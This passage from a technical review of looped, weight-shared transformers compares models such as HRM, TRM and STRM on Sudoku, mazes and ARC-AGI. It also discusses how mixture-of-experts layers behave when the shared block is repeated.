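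The full model, the Neural Data Router, also did well on bracketed arithmetic and ListOps. After training on expressions up to depth 5, it scored 98% and 99% at depths 7 and 8. Universal Transformers without the new parts scored between 47% and 79%. Unlike Ito's model, the Neural Data Router had to learn which operations were ready to compute.

The model with the copy gate still needed someone to choose the number of loops. Csordás and colleagues multiplied the length of the longest chain by the number of loops per operation, then added a few more. On the function task, where the longest chains had ten functions, 12 loops gave almost perfect accuracy, but ten gave only 75% with the functions in order and 62% with them reversed. Learned halting couldn't replace the copy gate. With relative positions and longer training, a model with learned halting reached 99% on functions in order but stayed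 at chance when they were reversed.

### Which help gives away the most?

The table ranks these kinds of help from least to most revealing. The ranking is a judgement, since some kinds provide different sorts of information.

| Help | What it reveals about a problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, nearest-match attention, relative positions | Nothing about the particular problem, though they favour some procedures | Csordás and colleagues |
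| Number of loops | How many steps the solution takes | Fan and colleagues |
| Adjacency mask | Which items can affect each other directly | Chen, graph task |
| Feedback at each loop | The order of the steps and, in training, the result of each | Altabaa and colleagues |
| Mask for the deepest brackets | Which operations to do next, at every loop and in every test problem | Ito and colleagues |

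The copy gate shows that even the least revealing help can matter a great deal. But supplying more information doesn't guarantee success. Kuo and colleagues found that looped addition models varied widely between runs even when the number of loops matched the length of the input. The puzzle-solving models in the next section get another kind of help, an identifier for each puzzle.

The usefulness of each kind of help also depends on whether it applies only during training or during testing too. Feedback at each loop requires worked solutions for the training problems but not for new ones. The bracket mask also applies during testing, but the model computes it from the input, so nobody has to label new problems. To design the mask, though, someone has to know in advance how to recognise the next operation, which is easy for bracketed arithmetic but may be most of the difficulty in answering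 a question in ordinary language.

On bracketed arithmetic and ListOps, the extra structure can also help a model generalise to more levels than it was trained on. The Neural Data Router was trained on five levels and tested on eight, while Ito's model was trained on two and remained exact at 30. The mask removes the need to learn which operation comes next, but it may not account for the whole gap because the two models differ in many other ways.

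In Ito's model, sharing still makes the trained step available at every level of nesting, which the mask can't do. As in the pointer example, an untied version with the same mask would have no trained layers for nesting deeper than in training, though nobody has reported training one. The ordinary looped transformer's collapse at depth 3 shows that sharing isn't enough unless the trained step also works beyond the training depths.

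## What do tiny recursive models show on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI?

The best-known results for small weight-shared models come from puzzles. In 2025, three such models, each trained from scratch, did well on puzzles that much larger language models of the time failed to solve. They run a few layers hundreds of times, but they also rely on frequent feedback, voting and thousands of altered copies of the training puzzles. Later studies have tried to separate the effect of looping from that of the other techniques.

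The models share three benchmarks. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles, on which a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, and the model has to mark a shortest path of more than 110 steps. ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and gives a few solved examples, usually two or three. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets two attempts. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

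### Fast and slow states

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based loosely on the brain, has 27 million weights in two four-layer transformers. One network updates a fast state, z_L, and the other a slow state, z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

Here x is the embedded puzzle, which the fast network receives at every step. The model updates the fast state twice and the slow state once, then repeats this cycle once. These six updates each run a four-layer network, for a total of 24 layers. The model then reads its answer from the slow state.

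An outer loop repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times, each time starting from the states where the last pass ended, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers. During training, the model gets feedback on its answer and updates its weights after every pass, a method called deep supervision. Gradients don't flow between passes. Within a pass, they flow only through the last step of each network. Wang's team justified this shortcut by assuming that the states have settled at a fixed point by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that this is unlikely after only four steps.

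During training, a learned halting rule determines when the model moves on to another puzzle. On Sudoku, the model averaged fewer than two passes per puzzle in training, but it makes all 16 at test time.

For Sudoku, the team made altered copies of each training puzzle by permuting the digits and rearranging parts of the grid. For ARC-AGI, they rotated, flipped, shifted and recoloured the grids. At test time, they ran the model on 1,000 altered versions of each ARC-AGI grid, reversed the alterations in its answers and submitted the two most common ones.

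### One network for both jobs

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two networks with one that has only two layers. It keeps a current answer y and some working notes z:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The puzzle x is an input only in the first job, which lets the network distinguish between the jobs. Three of these cycles make one pass of 42 layers, and gradients flow through the whole last cycle. Over 16 passes, the model applies each of its two layers 336 times.

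*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returned to something closer to the Universal Transformer. Its model (URM) loops a four-layer block eight times per pass and sends gradients through the last six loops. The feed-forward network also includes a short convolution that mixes each token with its neighbour. The table gives the published scores in per cent.

| Model | Distinct layers | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
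|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied transformer | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 8 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 2 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| URM, one attempt | 4 | 77.6 | – | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The TRM row combines results from two versions. The version that scored 87.4% on Sudoku uses a feed-forward network instead of attention to mix positions, and it scored zero on the mazes. The version with attention scored 74.7% on Sudoku and produced the other three results. Gao's team counted only the first attempt on ARC-AGI, and got 34.4% from HRM and 40.0% from TRM on ARC-AGI-1.

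When TRM came out, its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9% but trailed Grok 4's 16.0%. By December 2025, the highest score that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0%, according to LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, and 95.0% on the first version of the benchmark, according to LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The small models now score far below the best ARC-AGI solvers, but they remain useful for studying what looping adds when weights and data are scarce.

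### What is unfamiliar about the test puzzles?

The Sudoku and maze test puzzles are new examples of a familiar kind. Wang's team made sure that no Sudoku test puzzle was a disguised copy of a training puzzle, but the two sets have the same grid size and mix of difficulties. High scores after 1,000 training puzzles therefore show that a model can learn from little data, but not that it can handle unfamiliar structure.

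There is some evidence that HRM can't always generalise to unfamiliar puzzles. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that it can fail on a Sudoku with only one empty cell, which is trivial for anyone who knows the rules but looks quite unlike the hard puzzles in the training set.

Every ARC-AGI puzzle has a new rule, which seems to make it a much stronger test, but these models train on the solved examples from the evaluation puzzles, along with altered copies. Each version of a puzzle gets its own identifier, a learned vector that the model receives with the grid. At test time the model receives only the new grid and the identifier, not the solved examples.

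This is fair, since the answers to the test grids stay out of the training data, although it means that only the grid is unfamiliar at test time. The model has already trained on examples of the rule. Working out a rule from two or three examples is still hard, but the model does this through weight updates during training, and the loops at test time only have to apply the rule.

ARC Prize's August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, measured how much of HRM's score depends on training on the evaluation puzzles' solved examples. The original training set had 960 puzzles, 400 of them from the evaluation set. Training on those 400 alone lowered the score only from 41% to 31%. Most of the score therefore came from fitting the evaluation puzzles' solved examples, with a smaller contribution from rules learned on other puzzles.

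CompressARC takes this approach further. It has 76,000 weights and trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The untied transformer in the table, which trained on all 960 puzzles, solves about the same share.

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles that its developers had never seen, and it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. But the model can only handle puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data, so each new set requires another training run. The run for 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles took over nine hours.

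Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the identifiers on a public copy of TRM. It solved 40% of the puzzles with the right identifiers and none with blank or random ones. This confirms that the model's ability to apply each rule is tied to a label it learned in training. It doesn't show that the model memorised answers, because the identifier is its only indication of which rule to apply, and a person who saw only the test grid would fail too.

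### Outer loops and voting on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize also replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept the rest of the procedure unchanged. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though it used less computation. The two performed equally well with a single pass.

The replacement transformer also ran inside the outer loop, so it too applied the same weights up to 16 times. The experiment shows that the separate fast and slow networks matter little on ARC-AGI, but it isn't evidence against weight sharing because it doesn't compare a looped model with a stack of distinct layers.

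The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing two passes instead of one in training raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit seems to come from using more passes in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

Early feedback did less harm here than in Chen's graph experiments, perhaps because HRM runs 24 layers before each answer. ARC-AGI also doesn't test longer chains the way the graph task did, so shortcuts of the kind Chen found might not show up.

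Roye-Azar and colleagues found a similar pattern in TRM, which solved 38.25% of the puzzles after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth. Two more steps made no difference. These figures include voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. Without voting, the model solved 29.25%, so voting added about 11 points, while the later recursion steps added about two. These results come from one trained model, and another might gain more from the later steps.

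ARC-AGI may need only a few steps. Wang's team found that extra passes barely helped HRM on ARC-AGI, whereas on Sudoku a model trained with up to eight passes improved when it ran 16.

### How good is an untied model on the same puzzles?

In the table of published scores, the untied transformer does far worse than HRM. It has as many weights as HRM, but it runs its eight layers only once, so HRM's advantage could come from depth. Trained on 1,000 Sudokus, the untied model solved none of the test puzzles. Trained on the full set of 3.8 million, it solved 16.9%. Adding layers helped, but making it wider did not.

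Gao's team made a better comparison on ARC-AGI-1. Their looped model ran a plain four-layer block, without the convolution, eight times, and their untied model had 32 layers of the same width. Both had the same effective depth and did the same amount of arithmetic per pass, but the untied model stored eight times as many weights. The looped model scored 40.0% and the untied one 23.75%.

This kind of comparison best isolates weight sharing, and the gap is large, but the untied models may not be a fair baseline. Gao's eight-layer untied model of the same width scored 8.5%, and a wider one with 16 layers scored zero on the first attempt. The zero looks like failed training, so the settings may not have suited untied models. It is also unclear whether the untied models ran inside the outer loop, because the count of arithmetic operations excludes that loop.

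Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, got a very different result from an untied model with eight layers. The table compares the three studies on ARC-AGI-1.

| Study | Attempts | Untied, 8 layers | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 21.0 | 40.3 (HRM) |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 | 8.5 | 40.0 (plain 4 × 8) |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 1 | 30.8 | 32.0 (HRM), 53.0 (their own) |

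In the last row, the untied model is 1.25 points behind HRM. That is five puzzles out of 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With two attempts the gap is larger, with the untied model at 33.5% and HRM at 40.3%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues don't state the untied model's width, its number of weights or how they tuned it, so it is hard to say why it did so much better than Gao's. Since untied models of the same depth can score anywhere from 8.5% to 30.8%, a looped model's lead over one of them is weak evidence that sharing weights helps.

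### From 8% to 71% with the same architecture

Shakhvalieva and colleagues also built tests in which the problems differ from the training data in a known way. In the arithmetic task, the model gets a list of numbers and a result and has to find the missing operations. The numbers are in reverse Polish notation, where each operation follows the numbers it applies to. For example, in

3 4 ? 5 ? = 35

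the answer is + and then ×, because (3 + 4) × 5 = 35. With up to eight numbers, there can be 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations to choose from. In training, the results were between 0 and 101. The OOD test used results from 102 to 201, with sets of numbers that were also new. It needs no more operations than training did, so it tests whether a model's search still works for unfamiliar values, not for longer chains.

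The Game of Life task gives the model a grid of live and dead cells and asks for the grid after k updates of a fixed rule. The OOD tests use new starting patterns, or ask for up to ten more updates than the model had seen for that particular pattern. These are the percentages of completely correct answers on both tasks:

| Model | Arithmetic, familiar | Arithmetic, OOD | Life, familiar | Life, OOD |
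|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, 8 layers | 78.5 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| HRM | 92.0 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| TRM | 98.8 | 36.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| URM | 95.6 | 28.5 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Shakhvalieva's model | 96.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 65.8 |

Shakhvalieva's own model has 13.6 million weights in one four-layer block. Like HRM, it keeps a fast and a slow state, but the same block updates both. If a step would change the fast state by more than 70% of its current size, the model scales the change down to that limit. A learned gate then sets how much of the change to apply. Training also used added noise and the same random dropout pattern in every loop, to make it more consistent. Together, these measures reduced the standard deviation between three runs on the Game of Life from about 3 points to 0.1.

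In the arithmetic tests, all four looped models beat the untied one on unfamiliar results, but the comparison can't separate the effect of sharing weights from that of depth because the untied model does far less computation. Shakhvalieva's model applies 48 layers per pass and makes 16 passes, so it does about 96 times as much work as the untied model, which runs eight layers once. The team describes the untied model as a control for recurrence, not as a match in computation.

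A second experiment shows how much the result depends on training. The team trained their model eight times on the arithmetic task with the same architecture, data, random seed and number of loops, varying only how far back the gradients flowed. Each pass has four cycles, and each cycle has two fast updates and one slow update. Each cell gives final accuracy on familiar results, then on OOD results.

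| Gradients flow through | Last cycle | Last 2 cycles | Last 3 cycles | All 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last fast update in each | 97.4 / 13.9 | 99.5 / 7.9 | 99.6 / 8.8 | 99.3 / 65.5 |
| Both fast updates in each | 98.1 / 23.7 | 96.3 / 71.2 | 95.9 / 47.5 | 89.1 / 59.9 |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy ranges from 7.9% to 71.2%, depending on the setting. At the low end, the looped model does no better than the untied one, despite its great depth. The setting with the highest in-distribution accuracy, 99.6%, peaked at 17.9% on the OOD test during training and ended at 8.8%. That setting and the one that scored 71.2% both send gradients through six updates, but not the same six.

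The gradient path may also explain why Shakhvalieva's model beats TRM on arithmetic. TRM sends gradients only through the last cycle, including all of that cycle's fast updates. With the equivalent gradient path, Shakhvalieva's model scored 23.7%, below TRM's 36.2%.

The team chose the 71.2% setting because it did best on this same test, which favours their model over the others. Each setting also had only one run. In earlier experiments, looped models with identical settings sometimes differed by tens of points on out-of-distribution problems, so some of the pattern in the table may be chance.

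The Game of Life results are harder to interpret. Most models are almost equally accurate on familiar and OOD problems, so the OOD problems don't seem to be harder. They require ten more updates than the model saw in training for the same starting pattern, but other patterns may have had longer runs, so they may not test greater depth. In one run the team examined closely, accuracy stopped improving after the first few passes, whatever the number of updates. The results also depended heavily on batch size. On this task the new model trained on 8,192 examples at a time, whereas the recipes for the older models use 768. When the team split the new model's batch into four parts and combined their gradients, which normally makes little difference, OOD accuracy fell from 63% to 38%.

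The same model scored 98.4% on Sudoku and 84.7% on the mazes. The Sudoku result isn't comparable with TRM's 87.4%, because Shakhvalieva's team trained on the full set of Sudokus, while TRM's published score came from training on 1,000. The team reports retraining the older models, but its Sudoku figures for TRM and URM match the published ones exactly.

Each of these scores also comes from a model trained on one task. When the team trained one model with 27.3 million weights on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together, the model scored 28% on arithmetic and essentially zero on the rest. Training stopped after 300 of the 2,000 planned epochs, so a longer run might have scored higher.

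### How much can the design be simplified?

Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that using one network for both jobs raised Sudoku accuracy from 82.4% to 87.4%. She also reported that using two layers instead of four, with about the same amount of computation, raised it from 79.5% to 87.4%. She suggests that a smaller network overfits less when data are scarce. If so, weight sharing helps here partly by limiting how much the model can memorise.

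But these comparisons give one number per setting, and TRM's results vary a lot. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained TRM twice on the same 1,000 Sudokus. Both runs peaked at about 88% accuracy, then fell to 70.0% and 84.6% by the end of training while still improving on the training puzzles. A five-point difference could therefore easily depend on when training stopped. Shakhvalieva's team compared one shared network with two separate ones, using the same total number of weights. Sharing helped on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate networks were slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life.

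Glass's team went further and removed the distinction between answer and working notes. Their model, STRM, has a single state s and one update:

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(norm(s) + x)

where norm rescales the state. The rate a differs across the numbers that make up the state. Those with a = 1 hold only the latest output, while the slowest, with a = 1/49, average over many steps. The model reads its answer only from the slower half, so a result has to persist for a while before it can affect the answer.

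With the same number of weights and the same computation as TRM, STRM finished training at 91.2% on Sudoku, compared with TRM's average of 77.3%. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 50.0%, against TRM's published 44.6%. On ARC-AGI-2 the difference was half a percentage point on 120 puzzles, too small to matter.

Removing the averaging gives the most informative result about weight sharing. The network was still looped, with the same weights and computation, and it solved over 99% of its training puzzles but scored only 55% on the test puzzles. Repeating one block therefore doesn't stop a model from memorising, even when the test puzzles are of a familiar kind, so something else in the design has to discourage it.

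Glass's team also found a mistake in TRM's maze training. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and the test accepts only the one that a particular search program would choose. TRM's code rotated and flipped the training mazes along with their paths, so the copies no longer followed the program's tie-breaking rule. When the team recomputed the paths, TRM reached 94.5% at its best, up from the published 85.3%. STRM did no better, at 94.2%. Correcting the training data improved accuracy by nearly as much as switching from HRM to TRM had.

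Extra passes at test time clearly helped on Sudoku, unlike on ARC-AGI. STRM was trained with at most 16 passes, and at test time it scored 85.1% with eight, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. Accuracy did not fall with extra passes in this range, perhaps because the slow averages keep an answer stable once the model has found it. The extra passes let the model solve more puzzles of the kind it had trained on, but nobody has reported whether they also help with larger grids or changed rules.

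## What changes when the shared layer is a mixture of experts?

The tiny puzzle models do well with few weights, but one small block may not have enough weights for a task that needs many facts or many different operations. Widening the block adds a lot of compute because every loop runs the whole block. To store as many weights as an untied 32-layer stack of width 256, a four-layer block looped eight times has to be √8 times as wide, about 724. It then uses eight times as much compute per token as the stack.

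Tan, Shen and colleagues (2023) give a general comparison of computation in *Sparse Universal Transformer*. An untied model with L layers of P weights each does about LP operations per token, while a shared block with the same LP weights, run L times, does about L²P. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer avoids most of this computation because each token uses only a few of the stored experts.

### One layer, different experts in each loop

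When a looped layer contains experts, its router chooses again in every loop. If h(t) is a token's hidden vector in loop t, the router computes one score per expert,

s(t) = W h(t)

and activates the experts with the highest scores. A softmax over those scores sets how much each active expert contributes. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, use this rule with two active experts out of eight. The weight matrix W and the experts stay the same from loop to loop, but h(t) changes, so the scores can change too.

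Suppose one position has to work out (3 + 4) × 5. In each loop, attention brings in the next number and marks the next operation with two entries of the hidden vector, (1, 0) for addition and (0, 1) for multiplication. The router scores expert A as 5 times the first entry and expert B as 5 times the second, and activates only one expert.

| Loop | Current value and next step | Marks | Scores of A and B | Expert used | Result |
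|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, then + 4 | (1, 0) | 5 and 0 | A, which adds | 7 |
| 2 | 7, then × 5 | (0, 1) | 0 and 5 | B, which multiplies | 35 |

For (3 × 4) + 5, the same two experts run in the opposite order. An untied stack that had learned to add only in an early layer and multiply only in a later one couldn't multiply first. A dense looped block could, but it would have to run both operations in every loop. Saunshi's construction has the same drawback, since it packs all the distinct layers of a stack side by side into one looped layer.

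Trained dense blocks switch between operations, and much of the switching seems to happen in attention. Wu and colleagues steered a frozen dense block to advance one or two nodes along a graph, and copied attention patterns between the two kinds of run. When they changed only the second layer's attention patterns in a one-hop run, replacing them with those from a two-hop run, two-hop answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

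The steering worked only for operations that the block had already learned. Wu's team trained five pairs of models that differed only in their feedback. Models trained to name the next node after every loop could be steered to take one hop with 100% accuracy, but two hops with only 13.2%. For models with feedback only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. Accuracy also fell with repetition, dropping to 56.3% by the third extra loop in a model steered to take one hop per extra loop. Experts might make more operations available to a looped block, but the block would still have to select the right one many times in a row.

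### The Sparse Universal Transformer

Tan and colleagues put experts into both the attention and feed-forward parts of a Universal Transformer's layer. The feed-forward experts work as described above. The attention experts each have their own query weights but share one set of keys and values, so different experts attend to the same information differently.

A router can easily fall into the habit of using the same few experts for everything. To prevent this, training rewards a high value of

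H(e) − H(e | h)

H(e) is the entropy of expert use across the whole batch, which is highest when all experts are used equally. H(e | h) is the average entropy of the router's choice for a single token, which is lowest when the router assigns all the probability to one expert. Expert use is averaged over all loops together, so an expert can be used in every loop or in only one without a penalty.

The model also has a new halting rule, called stick-breaking because each loop breaks off a share of what remains of a stick. If a small network gives a stopping probability q_l after loop l, the probability that the position stops exactly there is

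α_l = q_l (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_(l−1))

With q = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the first three loops get weights α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.36, which leaves 0.04 for later loops. The position stops computing when their total passes 0.999. Until then, other positions attend to an average of its states, in which each earlier state is weighted by its α and the current state by the remaining weight. Training also penalises the expected number of loops, Σ α_l l.

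On English-to-German translation, using a mixture of experts removed most of the extra computation that a wide shared block requires.

| Model | Weights | Multiplications | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, dense | 65M | 604M | 27.3 |
| Shared, dense | 64M | 1,998M | 29.3 |
| Shared, with experts | 66M | 787M | 29.2 |
| Shared, dense, larger | 105M | 3,707M | 29.6 |
| Shared, with experts, larger | 110M | 787M | 29.4 |

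The larger model with experts does about a fifth of the dense one's work and scores 0.2 points lower. Its cost is the same as the smaller model's because it has more experts but activates no more of them. (The untied score comes from an earlier paper, so it says less about sharing.)

### Longer formulas and new combinations

Tan's team then used a logic task to test generalisation to unfamiliar structure. The model reads two formulas and must name the relation between them, such as "a" entails "a or b". Training formulas had at most six logical operators, and test formulas had seven to twelve. Three further tests, A to C, held out certain combinations of operators from training, with C the hardest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

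| Test | LSTM | Untied transformer | Sparse Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 operators | 88 | 51 | 98 |
| 9 operators | 80 | 51 | 94 |
| 12 operators | 69 | 48 | 81 |
| New combinations, A | 80 | 53 | 97 |
| New combinations, B | 60 | 51 | 94 |
| New combinations, C | 59 | 51 | 52 |

The model did much better than the untied transformer everywhere except on C, where the LSTM beat both. It also ran more loops on average for formulas with more operators. Some experts seemed to specialise. The model mostly used one pair of attention experts for "and" and "or", which join two formulas, and used another pair for "not".

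However, Tan and colleagues didn't report results for a dense shared model on this task, so the whole improvement could come from sharing and halting rather than from the experts. The specialisation shows that the router treats operators differently, but a dense feed-forward network can also do that, since it receives the same hidden vectors.

On CFQ, the benchmark of questions and database queries, having more than one expert apparently didn't help. Tan's team searched over settings of their model, and the best one had a single expert, which makes it an ordinary dense Universal Transformer. It averaged 58.4% on the three tests with new sentence structures, and 56.9% without halting. The team suggests that CFQ is too small a task for extra capacity to matter.

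Most of the gain from the 20% or 30% of the earlier CFQ experiments to 58% probably comes from something other than sharing. Another group's Universal Transformer had scored 21.3%, about the same as an untied transformer, but Tan and colleagues scored 52.3% with a version of their own model modified to resemble it. They also trained on a simplified form of the database queries. In earlier work with the same simplification, the untied language model T5 scored 42.1%, but it had already trained on other text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

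The shared model also had only one expert on PCFG and SCAN, so the logic task is the only one of these tests that measures how a model with more than one expert handles unfamiliar structure. On PCFG, the shared model scored 87% on new combinations, compared with 76% for an untied transformer, and 62% on longer sequences, compared with 56%. This fits the earlier evidence that sharing helps on that benchmark. On SCAN's hardest recombination test, which uses "jump" in new commands, the shared model scored zero.

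### MoEUT and the case for a short block

Csordás, Irie and colleagues (2024), in *MoEUT*, retrained the Sparse Universal Transformer on ordinary text and found it clearly worse at language modelling than a dense untied transformer with the same number of weights. Most of the deficit came from the halting mechanism, but the model was still worse without it.

MoEUT has hundreds of small feed-forward experts per layer. Each attention head has ordinary queries and keys but uses two selected experts for its values and two for its output. The router gives each expert a separate score between 0 and 1 instead of using a softmax, in which raising one expert's score lowers the others.

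Two other changes matter for sharing in general. One is layer grouping, which repeats a short block of distinct layers (ABABAB) instead of a single layer. A single repeated layer has to hold all the experts, so each token uses only a tiny fraction of them, and the model has few attention heads. In an 18-layer model with 244 million weights, blocks of two layers worked best. Repeating one layer nine times and then the other nine times (AAABBB) was almost as bad as repeating a single layer throughout. The layers in a block seem to do different parts of one step, as Zhang's team found in their looped models for running products.

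The other change deals with the hidden vector, which tends to get longer with depth because each layer adds its output to it. Most transformers rescale the copy that each layer reads, but not the running total. An output of length 1 changes a vector of length 10 by a tenth, but a vector of length 40 by only a fortieth. Distinct layers can learn to produce longer outputs later in the stack, but a shared layer can't easily do so. MoEUT therefore rescales the vector only where the result goes into a softmax or a sigmoid, which includes the router, the queries and the keys. The path that carries the content has no rescaling, so longer inputs give proportionally longer outputs.

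With these changes, MoEUT slightly outperformed dense untied models with the same number of weights. On a standard collection of web text, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 13.24, compared with 13.40 for the dense model, at 244 million weights, and 10.90, compared with 11.15, at about a billion. It needed fewer multiplications, but training took 1.5 to 2 times as long because its code was less optimised.

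The comparison with an untied MoE model is more informative. Csordás and colleagues kept the width, the depth and the number of active experts the same, and adjusted the number of stored experts so that both models had the same number of weights. The shared model therefore had a few large pools of experts instead of many small ones. This design avoids the usual trade-off between matching weights and matching computation, and the shared model still did clearly better.

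But Csordás and colleagues did not test MoEUT on unfamiliar structure in that study. They cite earlier work, most of it on dense models, for the claim that sharing improves compositional generalisation, and they leave such tests of MoEUT to future work.

### Do tokens really switch experts between loops?

Lee and colleagues argue that experts help looped models because a token gets different experts on each pass. They ran an eight-layer block twice and recorded which two of the eight experts each token used. In seven of the eight layers, 25% to 53% of tokens had two new experts on the second pass, and 4% to 14% had the same two. In the remaining layer, 37% kept both.

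If a router picked two of eight experts at random each time, 54% of tokens would get two new experts and about 4% would get the same two. The trained router also switched experts, but somewhat less than a random one would, so switching alone doesn't show that the experts have learned useful roles for each loop.

Jaggi (2026), in *Tying the Loop*, found far more repetition. He trained 32-layer models with 32 experts per layer and shared all weights except the normalisation weights within groups of middle layers. A token had the same top expert in 73% to 83% of comparisons between layers in a group, compared with 3% by chance. The difference may be due to block size. His blocks had one or two layers, whereas a token in Lee's model passed through eight layers before it returned to the same router, so its hidden vector had more opportunity to change.

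He, Li and colleagues (2026) also report in *Looping Beyond Twice* that shared routers keep choosing the same experts, which they call expert selection collapse. Their evidence for this is weaker because they compared how much each expert was used in each loop, averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token uses expert A and then B, while another uses B and then A. Both experts are used equally in both loops, so the averages are identical even though neither token repeated an expert.

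Results also conflict on whether more switching helps. Jaggi gave each layer its own router while keeping experts and attention shared. Agreement on the top expert fell to between 13% and 19%, but prediction error changed by at most 0.009 nats, and not always for the better. He et al. made the same kind of change in a ten-layer block with nine loops, and perplexity fell from 19.83 to 18.62, or about 0.06 nats. Their model has several other unusual parts, including a running average of earlier attention outputs, and separate routers may help more when combined with them.

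### Sharing the experts but not the attention

Giving each layer its own attention weights had a more consistent effect, lowering error by 0.030 to 0.058 nats in every arrangement of 32 fine-grained experts that Jaggi tried. He concludes that distinct attention does more than distinct routing to make repeated layers useful.

This led him to a design called expert tying, in which groups of neighbouring layers share their experts but keep separate attention and routers. Jaggi notes that the language model Megrez2 already used such an arrangement. The first two and last two layers share nothing. They seem to have specialised roles at the input and output, since including them in the loop raised error by about 0.1 nats.

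Sharing experts across groups of four layers cut a language model from 7.12 billion weights to 3.50 billion. Its error barely changed, at 2.825 nats instead of 2.820, and its average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 47.5% instead of 47.4%. In three smaller models, sharing raised the error more, by between 0.048 and 0.067 nats. When Jaggi used the saved weights to give the shared layers four times as many experts, these smaller models had the same total size as the versions without sharing, and their error was about 0.03 nats lower.

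Wang, Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ordinary loops in *How to Loop MoE* (2026). They rearranged a block of eight layers with eight experts each, run twice, into a single layer with 64 experts, run 16 times. This kept the total number of experts and the expert computation per token the same. With separate attention weights for every pass, the flattened model was 0.012 nats better after 100 billion tokens. Sharing its attention made it 0.049 nats worse, but also removed about 63 million of its 554 million weights.

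More experts can also make additional loops worthwhile. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, describe the benefit of looping as an increase in the model's effective number of weights:

N_eff = N_act + κ₁ m^(−θ) N_loop (1 − exp(−(R − 1) / (κ₂ m^(−θ))))

N_act is the number of weights that a token uses, N_loop is how many of those weights are in the looped block, R is the number of loops, and m is the fraction of all stored weights that are active. The team fitted κ₁, κ₂ and θ to the results of many training runs. In a dense model, m is 1. Adding experts lowers m, which raises both the limit on what looping can add and the number of loops needed to get close to that limit. If θ were ½, reducing m to a quarter would double both.

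He et al. tested this trade-off by using fewer experts per visit as the number of loops grew, which kept computation almost constant. A model that ran its ten layers once with 26 active experts had a perplexity of 18.36. With five loops and four active experts, perplexity was 16.54. The looped version also used input injection and several stabilising parts, so looping may not account for all of the gain. Average benchmark accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

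### Could experts make unfamiliar problems harder?

All of this recent work measures how well models predict text or answer ordinary benchmark questions. A design that does better there could still do worse on new combinations or longer chains.

Suppose expert 3 stores the fact that Ben's sister is Cleo, because the router sends the token "Ben" there when a question names him. In the two-hop question about Ada's teacher, Ben appears only as part of a hidden vector in the second loop. If the router sends that vector to expert 7, the model can't retrieve the fact, even though it is stored in a shared layer. Zhang and Chen's dense looped model already had trouble using a bridge entity in this form. With experts, the router also has to identify the entity from the hidden vector to choose the right expert.

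Separate routers for each loop could make this worse. The second loop's router is trained only on the second loop's inputs, so it may never have learned where to send Ben. In the extreme case, each loop would use its own experts, and the model would behave like an untied stack. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in MoEUT and found that some experts were active almost only in the last layers, but most were active over a wide range of depths.

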